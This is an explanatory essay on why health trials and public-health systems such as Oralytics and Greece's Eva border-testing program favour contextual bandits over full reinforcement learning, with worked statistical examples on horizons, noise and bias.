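# Why bandit algorithms are preferred over full reinforcement learning in high-stakes online interventions

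## Bandits, full reinforcement learning and interventions on people

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which an algorithm learns from the results of its own decisions. Health apps and public services increasingly use it to decide when to contact people and what to send them. Researchers who use it in a health trial usually choose a simple form, the contextual bandit, which chooses an action based on a person's current situation and optimizes only the immediate reward. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler can find out which machine pays best only by playing them. Full reinforcement learning also estimates how an action changes the person's later states and rewards, and optimizes the total reward over time. This seems better suited to treating the same patient a hundred times, so the preference for bandits needs to be justified.

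### One reminder, decided two ways

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of Oralytics, a phone app for people at risk of dental disease. In the trial, 79 patients of Los Angeles dental clinics used the app for 70 days each, with an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing. Twice a day, an hour before the patient usually brushed, the app chose whether to send an encouraging message.

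A bandit decides whether to send a message by estimating how well a patient in her present situation will brush tonight with it and without it, then comparing the two estimates. Full reinforcement learning also has to estimate how the message will affect her situation tomorrow, how she will respond in that situation, and so on to day 70. Tonight's message might help her form a habit, or it might be the fifth this week and lead her to start swiping messages away unread. The bandit's two estimates can be the same in either case, because they cover only tonight's brushing.

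Suppose the designers describe the patient's situation with four yes-or-no facts, which makes 16 possible situations. The bandit then has 32 averages to learn, one for each situation with a message and one without. A full reinforcement learning algorithm that builds an explicit model of the patient has the same 32 averages to learn, plus, for each average, the chances of landing in each of the 16 situations next, which adds 480 free probabilities. One patient supplies 140 decisions. Designers of both kinds of algorithm reduce these numbers by assuming some structure (that effects add up, say, or that patients resemble each other), but the full reinforcement learning algorithm starts with many more numbers to learn.

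Bandits and full reinforcement learning share the same basic terms. The *state* is the information the algorithm has about the person at a decision point, a moment when it may intervene. In Oralytics, the state includes the time of day, recent brushing, recent app use and the number of messages the patient has recently received. The *action* is to send a message or not. The *reward* is the number the algorithm is designed to maximize, which in Oralytics is a function of brushing time in seconds. A *policy* is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action.

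Rewards are nearly always proximal outcomes, meaning responses measured soon after the action, but the intervention is meant to improve a distal outcome such as gum health. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review, treats it as a separate question whether optimizing a short-term behavioral proxy improves durable health. The same question applies to full reinforcement learning, because a sum of 140 brushing scores still does not directly measure gum health.

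No algorithm knows at the start which action works. *Exploration* means taking an action whose reward is uncertain, and possibly worse, in order to learn about it; exploitation means taking the one that looks best so far. Theorists measure the price of learning as *regret*:

regret after T decisions = expected total reward under the best policy − expected total reward under the algorithm

The best policy here means the best one in a class the analyst chose beforehand. Nobody can compute the figure in a real deployment, because nobody knows the best policy.

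### The two objectives

Write s for the state, a for the action and R for the reward that follows. The bandit's objective is the expected immediate reward:

r(s, a) = E[R | s, a]

In each state the best action is the one with the highest r(s, a), and the problem ends there.

Full reinforcement learning usually works with a Markov decision process, or MDP, a model in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Its objective is a sum of rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 up to 1 that multiplies each later reward once per step. Everything after the first term is γ times a sum of the same kind, begun one step later. That gives the Bellman equation for the value of an action, with S′ for the next state and a′ for the action taken there:

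Q(s, a) = E[R + γ · max over a′ of Q(S′, a′) | s, a]

When γ is 0, the second term vanishes, leaving E[R | s, a], the bandit's objective. A bandit is therefore the limiting case of a full reinforcement learner in which the horizon, the number of future decisions it counts, is one.

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the statistical problems, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that the process continues after each decision. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ) decisions. A discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of ten decisions, or five days of Oralytics messages. Covering all 140 decisions would require a discount factor of about 0.993.

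A bandit does worse than full reinforcement learning only when a delayed effect is large enough to change which action is best. Suppose a message adds 12 seconds to tonight's brushing, takes 15 seconds off tomorrow morning's, and has no effect after that. Its net value is 12 − 15γ, where γ is the discount factor. A bandit sets γ to 0, gets a value of 12, and sends the message. A full learner with γ at 0.9 gets −1.5 and doesn't send it. The decision changes at γ = 0.8. If the morning's loss were 5 seconds instead, the net value, 12 − 5γ, would be positive for every permitted γ, so both algorithms would send the message.

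### Thompson sampling

Most bandits in digital health trials choose their actions by Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling. It runs like this:

1. Start with a probability distribution over the possible effects of a message in each kind of situation. Before any data arrive the distribution is wide, unless the designers narrow it with results from an earlier study.
2. At the decision point, read the person's state.
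3. Draw one set of effects at random from the current distribution and treat it, for this one decision, as the truth.
4. Take the action with the highest expected reward under that draw.
5. Record the reward and update the distribution, either at once or at a fixed time. Oralytics updated weekly.

The algorithm picks each action with a probability equal to the chance, given the data so far, that it is the best one. Suppose the estimated effect of an evening message is 5 extra seconds of brushing, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. Assuming a normal distribution, the chance that the true effect is above zero is about 69%, so the app sends the message about 69% of the time. If more data leave the estimate at 5 seconds but cut the standard deviation to 2.5, that chance rises to about 98%, so exploration declines automatically as uncertainty falls.

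In health, this randomness may fade too far. In *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017), Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues pointed out that in most states a standard bandit ends up either almost always or almost never sending a message. They thought this was bad for the user's experience and unrealistic, since people's routines change and no model fits them perfectly. Their version first draws from the distribution to pick the best message, then computes the probability that sending it is better than sending nothing. It keeps that probability between a minimum and a maximum that the designers set from knowledge of the field. With a maximum of 80%, the 98% above becomes 80%.

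According to Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, the randomness also lets researchers estimate after the trial whether and when the messages worked, with minor modifications to the method. They say the method is popular in digital intervention trials because it makes random choices.

### A bandit world and a bandit algorithm

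The word "bandit" is used for both an environment and an algorithm, which Gazi and colleagues rightly call confusing. In a bandit *environment*, the current action has no influence on later states, so a causal diagram has no arrow from the action to the next state. This assumption is plausible when every decision concerns a new person, as when a trial assigns each arriving participant once to a treatment. A bandit *algorithm* learns with the discount factor set to 0, and a designer can use it in any environment, including one where actions do affect later states.

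Apps like Oralytics operate in such a world. They make a sequence of decisions about the same person, so Gazi and colleagues think the apps' environment is unlikely ever to be a bandit environment. Oralytics' designers plainly know this, because the state they chose includes the number of messages the patient has recently received, which depends directly on the algorithm's past actions.

The bandit can use the number to learn that a message achieves little after a heavy week, and then it will send fewer after heavy weeks. But it can't decide to hold back tonight so that next week's messages still work. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, find the same arrangement across recently deployed systems. Designers add hand-made features such as the recent dose of treatment, while the algorithm treats the context as exogenous, meaning that it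 comes from outside.

The mathematical guarantees for bandits need careful reading for the same reason. Greenewald and colleagues' theorem allows an adversary who has seen the whole history to choose each new context, so it holds even if earlier messages have shaped the person's present situation. But the regret in the theorem compares the algorithm with the best available choice in each context as it arose, not with a policy that would have led the person into better contexts. An algorithm could therefore have very low regret even if its messages wear the user out.

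Titles and labels also do little to distinguish bandits from full reinforcement learning. Trella and colleagues refer to "RL algorithms" throughout, and the largest trial so far has "reinforcement learning" in its title but used a contextual bandit in its treatment arm. Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024) observe in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* that a designer can add a term to a bandit's reward for the way an action may change future states. The algorithm is still built as a bandit, but its behavior approximates full reinforcement learning.

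### Interventions in daily life, and what is at stake

The systems discussed here are mostly just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs), which repeatedly decide whether and how to support a person during daily life. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* explains that decision rules specify how delivery should depend on "tailoring variables" such as the weather or the person's heart rate. Experts can fix these rules in advance, but this section concerns systems in which a learning algorithm updates them as people respond.

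Four recent trials give an idea of the range.

| Trial | Decision point | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics, for people at risk of dental disease | An hour before the usual morning and evening brushing | Message or none | A function of brushing, in seconds |
| MiWaves, for cannabis users aged 18 to 25 | After a check-in, twice a day | Message or none | Engagement with the app and its messages |
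| LowSalt4Life 2, for people with hypertension | Arrival at a grocery store or restaurant | Notification or none | Whether the person opens the app within 30 minutes |
| PEARL, for Fitbit users with low step counts | Once a day | One of six themes, in the morning or the afternoon | Steps over the next 24 hours, relative to the person's earlier baseline |

The rewards can seem mismatched with the aims. Gonzalez and colleagues, who built the LowSalt4Life 2 algorithm, wanted people to choose food with less sodium, but they could not observe those choices from a phone, so they used opening the app as the reward. They expected this proxy to fit less well by the last month, when someone who had learned to shop for low-salt food might no longer need the app. The algorithm would then send that person fewer notifications than the team would like. They accepted this because people respond less to repeated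 messages over time (habituation) and find them annoying (burden).

The term "high-stakes" fits the learning process as a whole better than it fits a single toothbrushing prompt. One badly timed message does almost no harm and is not comparable to a wrong dose of a drug. But exploration happens on real people, many of them patients, and it can harm or burden them or drive them to quit. Designers fear quitting most, because a person who deletes the app cannot benefit from any later improvement in the policy. According to Greenewald and colleagues, too few messages risk disengagement, and too many risk leaving the user overwhelmed or unresponsive to the prompts.

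Full reinforcement learning became known for its success in settings unlike online health interventions. Gazi and colleagues cite Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game in which a learning system beat champion human drivers. Its builders trained the system entirely in simulation, where crashes did no harm, and then deployed it as a fixed controller. The rules of driving did not change between training and the race. A health app has no comparably realistic simulator, so it has to learn during the intervention itself, from people who can leave. Its worst decisions tend to come early, when it has the least data.

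### How bandits became the default

Gonzalez and colleagues recount that bandit algorithms were used early on in adaptive clinical trials to steer patients toward the most effective treatments. Over the past decade the algorithms became prominent in marketing and e-commerce, and their use in mobile health is more recent. Greenewald and colleagues counted web advertising and news selection among their successes, and noted that actions in such domains have limited influence on future contexts. In *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions*, Lei, Tewari and Murphy (2017) made what they called a "first attempt" to treat tailoring just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) as a contextual bandit problem. HeartSteps, a series of trials of an app that suggests walks, then did much to establish the method in practice.

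In November 2025, Gonzalez and colleagues wrote that contextual bandits were the most common online reinforcement learning algorithms in digital intervention trials. Pulick and colleagues, who want the field to use algorithms that plan further ahead, wrote in May 2026 that recently deployed personalized just-in-time adaptive interventions used Thompson sampling bandits. *Automated Personalized Goal Setting for Individual Exercise Behavior*, a trial protocol from late 2025, specifies a contextual bandit for choosing people's exercise goals. In their review *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025) use bandits as the framework for tailoring interventions, but acknowledge that the usual assumption of a stable environment typically fails in programs meant to change behavior.

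The best count comes from *Unleashing the Potential of Reinforcement Learning for Personalizing Behavioral Transformations*, a systematic review by Weimann and Gißke whose search ran to November 2023. Of its 36 studies, 25 used bandits (17 of them contextual) and 11 used full reinforcement learning. According to the review's lists, 13 of the 36 trained an algorithm in a simulation built on earlier data, some of them alongside a live app. These 13 include five of the 11 full reinforcement learning studies and eight of the 25 bandit studies, so the overall count somewhat understates the bandits' lead among systems that have acted on people.

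PEARL is the most telling recent case because of its size. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users in four groups, one of which received nudges chosen by a learning algorithm. The team, mostly at Google, had plenty of participants and engineers but still used a contextual bandit. It said it did so because bandits capture rapid changes in a person's context and needs, and because they need less computation. For exploration, it preferred a simpler rule than Thompson sampling, mixing the action that currently looks best with actions drawn uniformly at random. Since the team chose a bandit even at this scale, scarce data can't be the whole explanation for why bandits are the default.

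Bandits are the default among *learning* algorithms, but a JITAI need not learn at all. In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies under a definition that requires only that support be triggered by, and fitted to, the person's current state. A fixed rule can meet that definition. The field is also small, and Susan Murphy, a statistician at Harvard, co-authored the papers by Lei, Greenewald, Zhang, Trella and Gazi, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be. The popularity of bandits does not show whether designers chose well, which depends on their reasons.

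### The argument in five premises

Those reasons reduce to five premises. Scarce data, the need to run unattended and the needs of later analysis are all reasons to avoid the added complexity of full reinforcement learning. They justify a bandit only if ignoring delayed effects does not ruin the intervention, so the argument depends heavily on the last premise.

1. Data are scarce and noisy. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason that trials most often use bandits: people receive the messages in the middle of ordinary life, where the signal is weak, and trials enroll a limited number of them. A simpler model is more biased, but its estimates swing less from one small sample to the next.

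2. The algorithm must run unattended. A trial's designers generally have to specify it in advance and can't rebuild it halfway through without spoiling the results. Gonzalez and colleagues add that its updates must neither break nor call for maintenance that the protocol did not foresee.

3. The data must support later analysis. A trial has to establish whether the intervention worked, by methods that the researchers fixed beforehand, and the way an algorithm learns can undermine those methods.

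4. Short-sightedness limits harm. A bandit judges every action by a result that arrives soon and that people can check. It will never impose a cost on someone today for the sake of a benefit that exists only in its own forecast.

5. The loss from ignoring delayed effects is small or repairable. Either the effects seldom change which action is best, or designers can put enough of them into the reward to recover most of what a bandit would miss. Pulick and colleagues dispute this for part of the population: in their simulations short-sighted methods sufficed for some types of patient, while for others planning ahead brought significant benefits.

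## Settings where each person is decided for only once

The assumption that an action does not affect later states is easiest to defend when the algorithm makes only one decision about each person, as it does in some clinical trials, at a border and in certain classroom experiments. Even in these settings, the assumption is worth checking.

### Clinical trials with shifting odds

In an ordinary trial of two treatments, every patient has the same chance of getting the new one, usually one in two. Response-adaptive randomization changes that chance as results come in, so that later patients more often get the treatment that seems to work better. William Thompson, after whom Thompson sampling is named, proposed the idea in 1933, and biostatisticians still disagree about it. Robertson, Lee and colleagues review the dispute in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020).

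Suppose that in a trial, 4 of the ten patients given the old treatment recovered, and 6 of the ten others given the new one did. If the designers started with no view about either recovery rate, the probability that the new treatment is better is now about 80%. Thompson sampling therefore gives the next patient an 80% chance of getting it. If she gets it, the chance for the patient after her rises to 85% if she recovers and falls to 74% if she doesn't. If the same recovery rates had come from 40 patients on each treatment, the next patient's chance of getting the new one would be 96%.

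The bandit model fits trials that assign each patient a treatment only once. The assignment may decide whether the patient lives, but the algorithm makes no later decision about her, so a longer planning horizon would add nothing. Regret is also a fair measure of performance, because no earlier assignment could have improved her health before she entered the trial. Infectious disease is an exception, because a vaccine that protects one participant may also protect the people she would have infected, possibly including other participants.

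Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of 200 patients in which one treatment worked 25% of the time and the other 35%. Assigning patients with equal odds produced 60 successes on average, and always choosing the better treatment produced 70. Thompson sampling produced 65, half of the possible gain. But in 14% of its trials, the worse treatment ended up with over 20 more patients than the better one, usually because it had done better by chance early on. This happened in 7% of trials with equal odds. With 654 patients, enough for an ordinary trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, Thompson sampling reached 220 successes out of a possible 229, compared with 196 for equal odds, and the share of its trials with a large imbalance toward the worse treatment fell to 4%.

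Despite such gains, few trials use the method. Its reputation suffered from a 1985 trial of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, in critically ill newborns. The trial assigned treatments using an adaptive rule that works like drawing balls from an urn and changing the mix after each result. The one baby who received conventional treatment died, and the eleven who received ECMO survived. Critics distrusted a comparison with only one control patient, and a second trial followed with fixed odds. Robertson and colleagues largely blame this controversy for how rarely trials used adaptive odds over the next 20 years. More recent trials, such as I-SPY 2 in cancer and REMAP-CAP in pneumonia, have brought the method back as one part of larger designs.

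Critics also say that adaptive odds reduce statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. Thompson sampling often does, because it leaves few patients on one treatment and makes the final split depend on luck. Defenders reply that other adaptive rules preserve power. One such rule uses the split that minimizes the expected number of failures for a fixed level of power. In the 25% versus 35% example, it puts about 54% of patients on the better treatment but produces only 61 successes, compared with 60 under equal odds. It therefore gives up most of the benefit to patients that motivated adaptive odds. The trade-off is less severe with several treatments. Robertson and colleagues cite rules that, in some scenarios, produce more successes than equal odds and have more power to confirm the best treatment.

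Time trends are a more awkward problem. If patients who enroll later are healthier, and the algorithm by then assigns most of them to the new treatment, that treatment will look good partly because of who received it. In simulations that Robertson and colleagues describe, a trial of 100 patients compared two equally good treatments while the underlying success rate rose by up to 24 percentage points. A rule designed to preserve power wrongly declared a difference about 5% of the time, as intended, regardless of the trend. A variant of Thompson sampling did so 9% of the time with no trend and almost 15% of the time with the steepest one. The error rate of a rule that prioritized patient benefit rose from 5% to almost 25%.

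Defenders answer that a trend must be large to do serious damage, and that analysts can remove the error by comparing patients only with others who enrolled at about the same time, although this reduces statistical power. A time trend does not violate the one-step assumption, because the patients change for reasons unrelated to the algorithm's choices. Full reinforcement learning would be no better protected against such a trend.

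### Late results and delayed effects

An algorithm can adapt only to results it has. If a trial enrolls its last patient before the first outcome arrives, response-adaptive randomization is useless. Simulations can hide this difficulty. *A Contextual-Bandit-Based Approach for Informed Decision-Making in Clinical Trials* (Varatharajah and Berry, 2022) replays data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients as if a contextual bandit had chosen among four treatments, with a common heart-rhythm disorder as the context. Success meant leaving the hospital alive within two weeks. The algorithm updates after each patient, before choosing the next patient's treatment, but in a real trial many more patients could arrive during those two weeks.

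The usual reply is that the algorithm can update whenever results come in. Robertson and colleagues report that, in simulations of several adaptive rules, power was essentially unaffected when over 60% of responses were available by the end of recruitment. Trials can also use an earlier measurement in place of a slow outcome, as one trial in depression did. In *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* (2026), an adaptive rule detected the treatment difference in all 400 simulated trials even when response data came late, but the difference was too easy to detect for these simulations to reveal a modest loss of power. The design in *Covariate-Adjusted Response-Adaptive Design with Delayed Outcomes* (2025) models the delay itself, allowing it to vary with the treatment and the patient's characteristics. This helps when results come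 back more slowly on one treatment, because more evidence about that treatment is still on the way than the results in hand suggest.

A late result is different from a delayed effect. Doctors may not learn for six months whether a stroke patient can live independently, but that outcome still belongs to the one treatment decision. The algorithm has the right objective and only has to wait for the result before matching it to that decision. A delayed effect occurs if, for example, tonight's message makes someone ignore next week's messages. The bandit will then attribute next week's poor brushing to next week's actions, even if every brushing score arrives on time, so waiting for more complete data won't correct the error.

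### Eva at the Greek border

The best-known bandit in public health, a system called Eva, had to work with late results. In the summer of 2020, the Greek government wanted to readmit tourists but could test only about a sixth of arriving households for COVID-19. From August 6 to November 1, Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry, using a form that each household filled in at least a day before arrival. The aim was to find as many asymptomatic infected travelers as possible over the season. Eva's designers published the results in *Nature* in 2021.

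Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues first had to decide which travelers to treat as alike. The form recorded age group, gender and one of some 17,000 regions of origin. Separate estimates for every combination would have required over 500,000 groups, but two weeks of testing yielded only about 67,000 results, and only about 2 in 1,000 travelers were infected. According to *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, they began with one group per country, then used a regression to find ages, genders or regions whose results differed clearly from what the country alone predicted. If Madrid stood out, for instance, "Spain" became two groups, Madrid and the rest of Spain. Over the whole summer, the procedure split off a handful of regions but no age groups or genders.

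Small groups still gave erratic estimates. One positive in 100 tests is a rate of 1%, five times the typical figure, but it could easily be luck. Eva therefore pulled each group's rate toward the average, more strongly when the group had few tests:

estimated rate = (S × average rate + n × group's observed rate) / (S + n)

Here n is the number of tests the group had in the past two weeks, and S, which the designers fitted from the data, sets how strongly the estimate is pulled toward the average. If S were 300 and the average 0.2%, the group with one positive in 100 tests would get an estimate of 0.4%. Without this correction, the estimates were less accurate than assuming that nobody was infected.

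Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results, and internet connections at remote ports were unreliable, so Eva had to fix each day's choices at the start of the day. An algorithm that explores sends tests to groups whose rates are uncertain. Since that uncertainty doesn't fall until results arrive, the algorithm would keep sending tests to the same group, possibly thousands of them. The designers therefore updated the estimate as soon as Eva assigned a test, using the expected result. For a group with an estimated rate of 0.2%, each pending test counted as 0.002 of a positive and 0.998 of a negative. This left the estimated rate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so the algorithm stopped exploring a group once enough tests were pending.

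Using data for September 1, the designers compared a country with an estimated 2.89 infections per 1,000 travelers and one with 0.54. Without the adjustment, the algorithm would have tested about 30% of arrivals from the riskier country and over half of those from the safer one. With it, the algorithm tested nearly everyone from the riskier country and very few from the safer one.

Eva still needed some exploration. If it had tested only the riskiest groups, within days it would have had no recent data on moderate-risk groups and could have missed a sudden outbreak among them. It ranked groups by an index, the sum of each group's estimated infection rate and the value of learning more about that group. The index looked only one day ahead because test data went out of date quickly. This look-ahead does not make Eva a full reinforcement learning system, because it concerns only the information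 the algorithm will have the next day.

During the peak season, Eva found about 1.85 times as many infected travelers as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta report in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* that this ratio fell to 1.36 in the off-peak season, when fewer tourists came and Greece could test a larger share of them. At the peak, Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infected travelers as rules based on each country's published cases, deaths or positive tests would have. These are estimates, because no port tested at random for comparison. The designers reweighted Eva's results by how likely it had been to test each kind of traveler, a standard method that gives weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Even so, the review *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* found few systems that had solved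 large problems in practice and singled Eva out for praise.

Most infected travelers were still not detected. Exemplars in Global Health's *machine learning tool slowed the spread of covid in greece* reports that Eva caught about 40% of them. But a sixth of arrivals were tested, and Eva found 1.85 times as many infections as random testing, which implies a share closer to a third.

A missed traveler can infect other people, but this matters for the choice of algorithm only if it changes whom to test. If missed travelers from every group infect the same number of people on average, counting those infections multiplies all the groups' rewards by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. But suppose one group has 3 infected travelers per 1,000, who each infect one other person, and another has 2 per 1,000, who each infect two. A thousand tests would prevent three further infections from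 the first group and four from the second, yet Eva would test the first group first. Giving more weight to travelers likely to infect more people would correct this without requiring the algorithm to plan ahead.

The one-step assumption also requires that today's tests not affect tomorrow's arrivals. This mostly holds here, because catching an infected tourist in Athens barely affects the infection rate in Madrid. But officials also used Eva's estimates to decide which countries' travelers had to show a negative test before coming, and such rules can change who arrives. Eva's objective did not include this effect.

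### A prompt in a programming course

Musabirov, Zavaleta Bernuy and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities for Adaptive Experiments to Enable Continuous Improvement in Computer Science Education*, ran an adaptive experiment in a university programming course with over 1,000 students. After answering a multiple-choice question, a student did or did not see a prompt to explain the answer. The reward was a correct answer to a second question on the same point, which followed immediately. Each student had an even chance of being assigned by Thompson sampling or by a coin flip, so the researchers could compare the two methods. They also warned that students who do their homework early may differ from those who leave it late, much as early and late patients differ in a trial.

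For this homework problem, the algorithm decides once per student. But the student goes on to the next lesson, where a habit of explaining answers might help or grow tiresome. Musabirov and colleagues accept that a quick reward must be based on a question that correlates strongly with results in the whole course.

Such a correlation is not guaranteed. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) studied an online tutor that gave randomly chosen help after a wrong answer. Success on a second attempt at the same question had a correlation of only 0.04 with success on the next question, and 0.27 with estimates of students' ability. An algorithm that rewards the second attempt could therefore favor help that does little for the next question, such as a hint that nearly gives away the answer. The near-zero correlation means that the immediate reward would be a poor guide to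 any delayed effects of the help, though it doesn't prove that such effects exist.

Other educational experiments make repeated decisions for each person. *Increasing Students' Engagement to Reminder Emails Through Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) describes a bandit that chose among reminder emails each week for the same students in a programming class. By the fifth week, a student's response may depend on the previous four emails. The software and the reward can look just like those of a one-off experiment, even though the one-step assumption is much less plausible.

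### When the same person comes back

Gazi and colleagues note that much of the statistical work on reinforcement learning for interventions on people has focused on adaptive experiments, which generally make one decision per person. They consider a true bandit environment unlikely once decisions about a person repeat. Much of the theory of bandits therefore applies to the setting where the one-step assumption is most plausible, and Eva, their most impressive public deployment, also belongs to that setting.

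A bad assignment for one patient in a trial doesn't affect the next patient, but an app that sends someone too many messages this week may have to make next week's decision for the same person in a worse state. The app also learns from data that its own choices have shaped. Eva's 1.85-fold gain is good evidence that a bandit can learn quickly from late and scarce results, but it is not evidence that a bandit can safely ignore delayed effects where they exist. Using a bandit for repeated decisions about the same person therefore needs a separate justification.

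## Too little data and too much noise to learn long-run effects

An app that makes 140 decisions about the same person could, in principle, learn how each message affects the later ones. The statistical argument for using a bandit instead is that a trial rarely yields enough data for this, and that acting on bad estimates of delayed effects can be worse than ignoring them. Trella, Zhang and colleagues, who designed the toothbrushing app Oralytics, gave this reason before their trial began. They wrote in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2023) that they did not expect to learn the many parameters that full reinforcement learning requires, because the outcomes were so noisy and there was so little data per user.

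*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of the noise to things the app often can't observe, such as a person's mood, stress or company. The prompt usually has a small effect on the next reward. Trella and colleagues (2023) give figures from an earlier study that sent no messages, in which 32 people skipped 38% of their brushing sessions and brushed for 86 seconds on average. If that average counts skipped sessions as zero seconds, the skipping alone produces a standard deviation of about 67 seconds. A message that added 7 seconds would then have an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations.

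### How many decisions a delayed effect takes

A standard formula gives the number of decisions needed to detect an effect of d standard deviations, comparing decisions with a message to decisions without one:

decisions per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.1, the formula requires about 1,570 decisions per arm, or 3,140 in all.

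To learn whether a message improves brushing over the coming week, the designers would have to add up 14 brushing scores, starting with tonight's. If the scores vary independently, their sum has 14 times the variance of a single score, so detecting the same total effect takes 14 times as many decisions, about 44,000. The Oralytics trial had 72 participants with usable data and 140 decisions each, for a total of 10,080. That is about three times as many as the immediate effect requires, but less than a quarter of what the weekly total requires.

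Fewer decisions would be needed if delayed effects added up. If a message improved each of the 14 scores by 0.1 standard deviations, the total effect would be 14 times as large, and about 220 decisions would be enough to detect it. The effect on the weekly total becomes easier to detect than the immediate effect once it is more than about 3.7 times as large (the square root of 14). A message that builds a lasting habit might have an effect that large.

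Long-run effects are hard to learn when a message helps tonight but does a little harm in each later session. Suppose it adds 7 seconds tonight and takes 1 second off each of the next 13 sessions, for a net loss of 6 seconds. With 10,080 decisions, the trial would easily detect tonight's benefit, but the smallest effect on the weekly total that it would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 14 seconds, so it would probably miss the net loss.

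Personalization needs a lot of data even without delayed effects. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between a message's effects in the morning and in the evening takes about 12,600 decisions, which is four times as many as detecting an average effect of that size and more than Oralytics had. Bandits can run short of data too, as one did in work on Keheala, a support service for tuberculosis patients in Kenya.

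Whether there is too little data also depends on the size of the trial. PEARL, the step-count trial with 13,463 Fitbit users, made one decision per person per day. If its four groups were about equal in size, the group with the learning algorithm produced 44,000 decisions in about two weeks.

Full reinforcement learning can use the Bellman equation to estimate long-run effects without relying on raw weekly totals. It estimates how a message changes tomorrow's state and combines that with an estimate of each state's value. Many decisions contribute to each of those estimates, which reduces the noise. But the method works only if the state contains everything that carries the effect forward. If a message irritates someone and no sensor records the irritation, the estimate will leave out that part of the effect.

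### Bias and variance

The *bias* of an estimate is its average error over many repetitions of the study, and its *variance* is how much it changes from one sample to the next. A bandit's estimates are biased because they leave out delayed effects, but they have lower variance because they include noise from only one reward per decision. A longer horizon reduces the bias but adds noise.

Suppose a message adds 5 seconds to tonight's brushing but reduces brushing over the rest of the week by a total of 3 seconds. Sending it is right because the net gain is 2 seconds. A bandit estimates the immediate effect, while a full reinforcement learner estimates the total effect over 14 sessions. With a standard deviation of 67 seconds, data from eight Oralytics participants would give a standard error of 4 seconds for the bandit's estimate and 15 seconds for the full learner's. The table shows how often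 each would choose correctly in this case and in one where the later loss is 8 seconds, which makes sending wrong.

| Loss over the rest of the week | Data from | Bandit is right | Full learner is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds (should send) | 8 people | 89% | 55% |
| 3 seconds (should send) | 128 people | nearly 100% | 70% |
| 8 seconds (should not send) | 8 people | 11% | 58% |
| 8 seconds (should not send) | 128 people | nearly 0% | 79% |

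When the later loss is 3 seconds, the bandit's bias doesn't change the decision, and the bandit clearly outperforms the full learner at both sample sizes. When the loss is 8 seconds, more data makes the bandit more likely to choose the wrong option. The full learner improves with data in both cases, but with eight people it does only slightly better than chance.

When data are scarce, a bandit is the better choice only if delayed effects rarely change which decision is best. A small trial can't establish that this is true, because if it has too little data to learn delayed effects, it also has too little to rule them out.

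### Planning with a shorter horizon

A designer can also choose a horizon between one decision and the whole trial. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when an algorithm has to estimate its model from limited data, it can find a better policy by planning with a discount factor smaller than the true discount factor used to evaluate the policy.

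They explain this as overfitting, which means mistaking accidents of the sample for real patterns. If the rewards are known and there are no ties, the only optimal policy at a planning discount factor of 0 is to take the action with the highest immediate reward in every state. As the discount factor rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on the transition probabilities (the chances of moving from each state to each other state). With 16 states and two actions there are 65,536 policies, and at a high enough discount factor at least 16,384 of them could be optimal. An algorithm that chooses among thousands of policies using little data may well pick one that looks good by luck.

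Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting loss, the value that the policy gives up compared with the best one:

loss ≤ R(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √(log(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

Here γ* is the true discount factor, γ is the one used for planning, and R is the largest possible reward. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ.

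The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ*. The second is the loss from estimation error, which rises with γ and falls as data accumulate. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies 1/(1 − γ)² by 25. Because the estimation loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, keeping it constant would then take at least 625 times as much data.

The team tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The algorithm learned from 5 to 50 sequences of ten random decisions each. In a typical problem, the loss was lowest at intermediate planning discount factors and high at both ends of the range. The best planning discount factor rose from roughly 0.4 with 5 sequences to roughly 0.65 with 50, or from a horizon of about 1.7 decisions to about 2.9.

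This is good evidence for short horizons but weaker evidence for bandits, because the best average discount factor was well above a bandit's 0 even with the least data. The theorem also gives bandits little support. With a true discount factor of 0.99 and a planning discount factor of 0, its bound allows a loss of 99R from short-sightedness alone, and no policy can lose more than 100R.

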